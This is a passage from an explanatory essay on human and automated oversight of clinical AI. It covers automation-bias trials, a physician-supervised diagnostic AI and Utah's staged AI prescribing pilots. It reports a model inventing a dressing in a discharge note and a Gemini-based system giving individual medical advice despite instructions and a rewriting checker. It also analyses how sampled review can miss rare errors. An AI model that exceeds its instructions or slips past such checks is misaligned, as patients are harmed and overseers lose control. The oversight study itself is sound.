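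One misread number can badly distort a standard estimate of kidney function, which is proportional to body weight. If the model reads 59 kg as 95 kg, the estimate is 61% too high, so a patient with poor function (40 ml a minute) appears to have 64. The rule for apixaban might then allow too short a break from the drug. A model judge may not catch the error, since Ghafouri's judges usually missed misreported values.

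It would help to show clinicians which facts matter most. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials in which GPT-4.1 extracts the facts and a solver makes the decision. The solver also returns the assumptions it made and the conditions that determined the outcome. For the gallbladder patient, such a list might contain the kidney result and the type of anaesthetic. A nurse could confirm those two facts in a minute, much faster than rereading the entire record.

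### What physicians catch

Unlike a rubric or a solver, a clinician can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for and can ask the patient which tablets they have at home. But the clinician has to notice that something is wrong, and a fluently written plan can make that harder.

Physicians catch some of the content that language models invent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians finished notes that a language model had drafted. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the error, but the least experienced one left it in. One error is not enough to estimate a detection rate, but it shows that a physician's approval doesn't prove a document is correct.

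Unlike model judges, physicians seem to catch omissions about as often as other errors, according to the study that Fox and colleagues cite. But they may not catch most of either.

Bad advice can also make physicians' own reasoning worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. One group saw correct suggestions for six invented patients, while the other saw suggestions with serious errors for three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second scored 73.3%, according to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter.

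If the bad advice affected only the three faulty cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it can't show whether these physicians would have done better without AI. It shows that training and the freedom to ignore the AI didn't fully protect them from the bad advice.

Warnings may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three models from different families. They scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice. But if all three models share the same false belief about apixaban, the light will be green for a dangerous plan,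 and the surgeon may trust the plan more than they would have without the light.

The most relevant trial for clinical plans tested physicians as supervisors of an AI. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted notes with a diagnosis and a management plan. An experienced primary care physician edited each note and decided whether to send the advice. For comparison, junior physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same rules. The supervisors didn't know who had written each note.

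The approved diagnoses and plans were better when the AI had done the first stage. Reviewing its notes also took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the supervisors' edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13, although the effect on management plans was less pronounced. Independent physicians approved of the supervisor's final decision in half of the cases, and when they disapproved, it was usually because the note had been poorly edited. The figures were worse when clinicians had written the notes, so the difficulty isn't specific to AI.

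Vedadi and colleagues didn't plant errors, so the trial couldn't measure how often supervisors catch them. Most of the team works for Google, which built the system, and the supervisors were new to this way of working. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also several generations old. With better drafts, supervisors would have fewer errors to correct, but they would also be reminded less often that drafts can contain errors.

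Human review works only if it happens before anything reaches the patient. The AI had instructions not to give individual medical advice during the interview, and another component checked each reply and could rewrite it up to three times. Even so, independent physicians found such advice in six interviews (10%), and those patients received it before any supervisor had seen it.

Errors are also much rarer in practice than in these trials. In the earlier illustration, 43 of the 9,350 plans that passed the rubric were unsafe, or about one in 217. A surgeon who reads 20 passed plans a week would see an unsafe one about every 11 weeks. The surgeon probably won't read the 217th plan as carefully as the first, or as carefully as physicians read six cases in an experiment.

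It might be more reliable to have the surgeon enter the date of the last apixaban dose before seeing the AI's plan. A program could then compare that date with the one in the plan and flag any difference. The plan wouldn't influence the surgeon's answer, and fatigue wouldn't affect the comparison. None of these trials tested this approach, and it would work only for decisions that someone had identified in advance.

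### Limiting what the AI may prescribe

Another approach is to make errors less harmful by limiting what the system can do. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Patients answer questions and scan their face with a phone. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that the AI can choose only from a short list of drugs that patients apply to the skin, and that the company's clinicians handle anything else (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

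This restriction provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Isotretinoin, an oral drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. If the prescribing software accepts only the listed drugs, the AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, even if it misjudges a patient. The listed drugs can still irritate the skin, and some acne treatments of this kind, such as tazarotene, are unsuitable during pregnancy.

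A list of permitted drugs also does little to prevent omissions. If the AI mistakes an infection or another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless, but the patient goes without the right treatment. Weekly check-ins and the option to message a physician should catch some of these cases.

Physician review loosens in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company:

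| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Starting with full review makes sense because it produces evidence about the system while physicians can still stop its mistakes. But meeting these targets would be only limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious adverse events could still be as high as 3% if none occurred in 100 patients, or 0.6% if none occurred in 500. An AI could also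 agree with physicians on 95% of patients and disagree on the 5% who most needed a different treatment.

The last stage could miss rare errors for a long time. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them has a dangerous error that causes no obvious side effect, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot at 12 months, which leaves at most about nine for this stage. Over nine months, the sample would have a 39% chance of missing every one of these errors.

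Utah has set stricter targets for another company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's earlier renewal pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Board members later helped develop the acne pilot.

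The acne agreement states that it isn't an endorsement by the state, and it bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Keeping the company liable gives it a strong reason to be careful and lets injured patients seek compensation, but it can't prevent an injury.

An agent that plans surgery can't be limited to low-risk actions, because every operation carries serious risks. A hospital could still restrict which parts of the plan the agent writes. It might let the agent draft the operative steps but have a pharmacist write all instructions about blood thinners. A fixed rule would then block the operation until the pharmacist had signed those instructions. For the gallbladder patient, the agent's failure to mention apixaban would matter much less, as long as someone had found out that the patient takes it.
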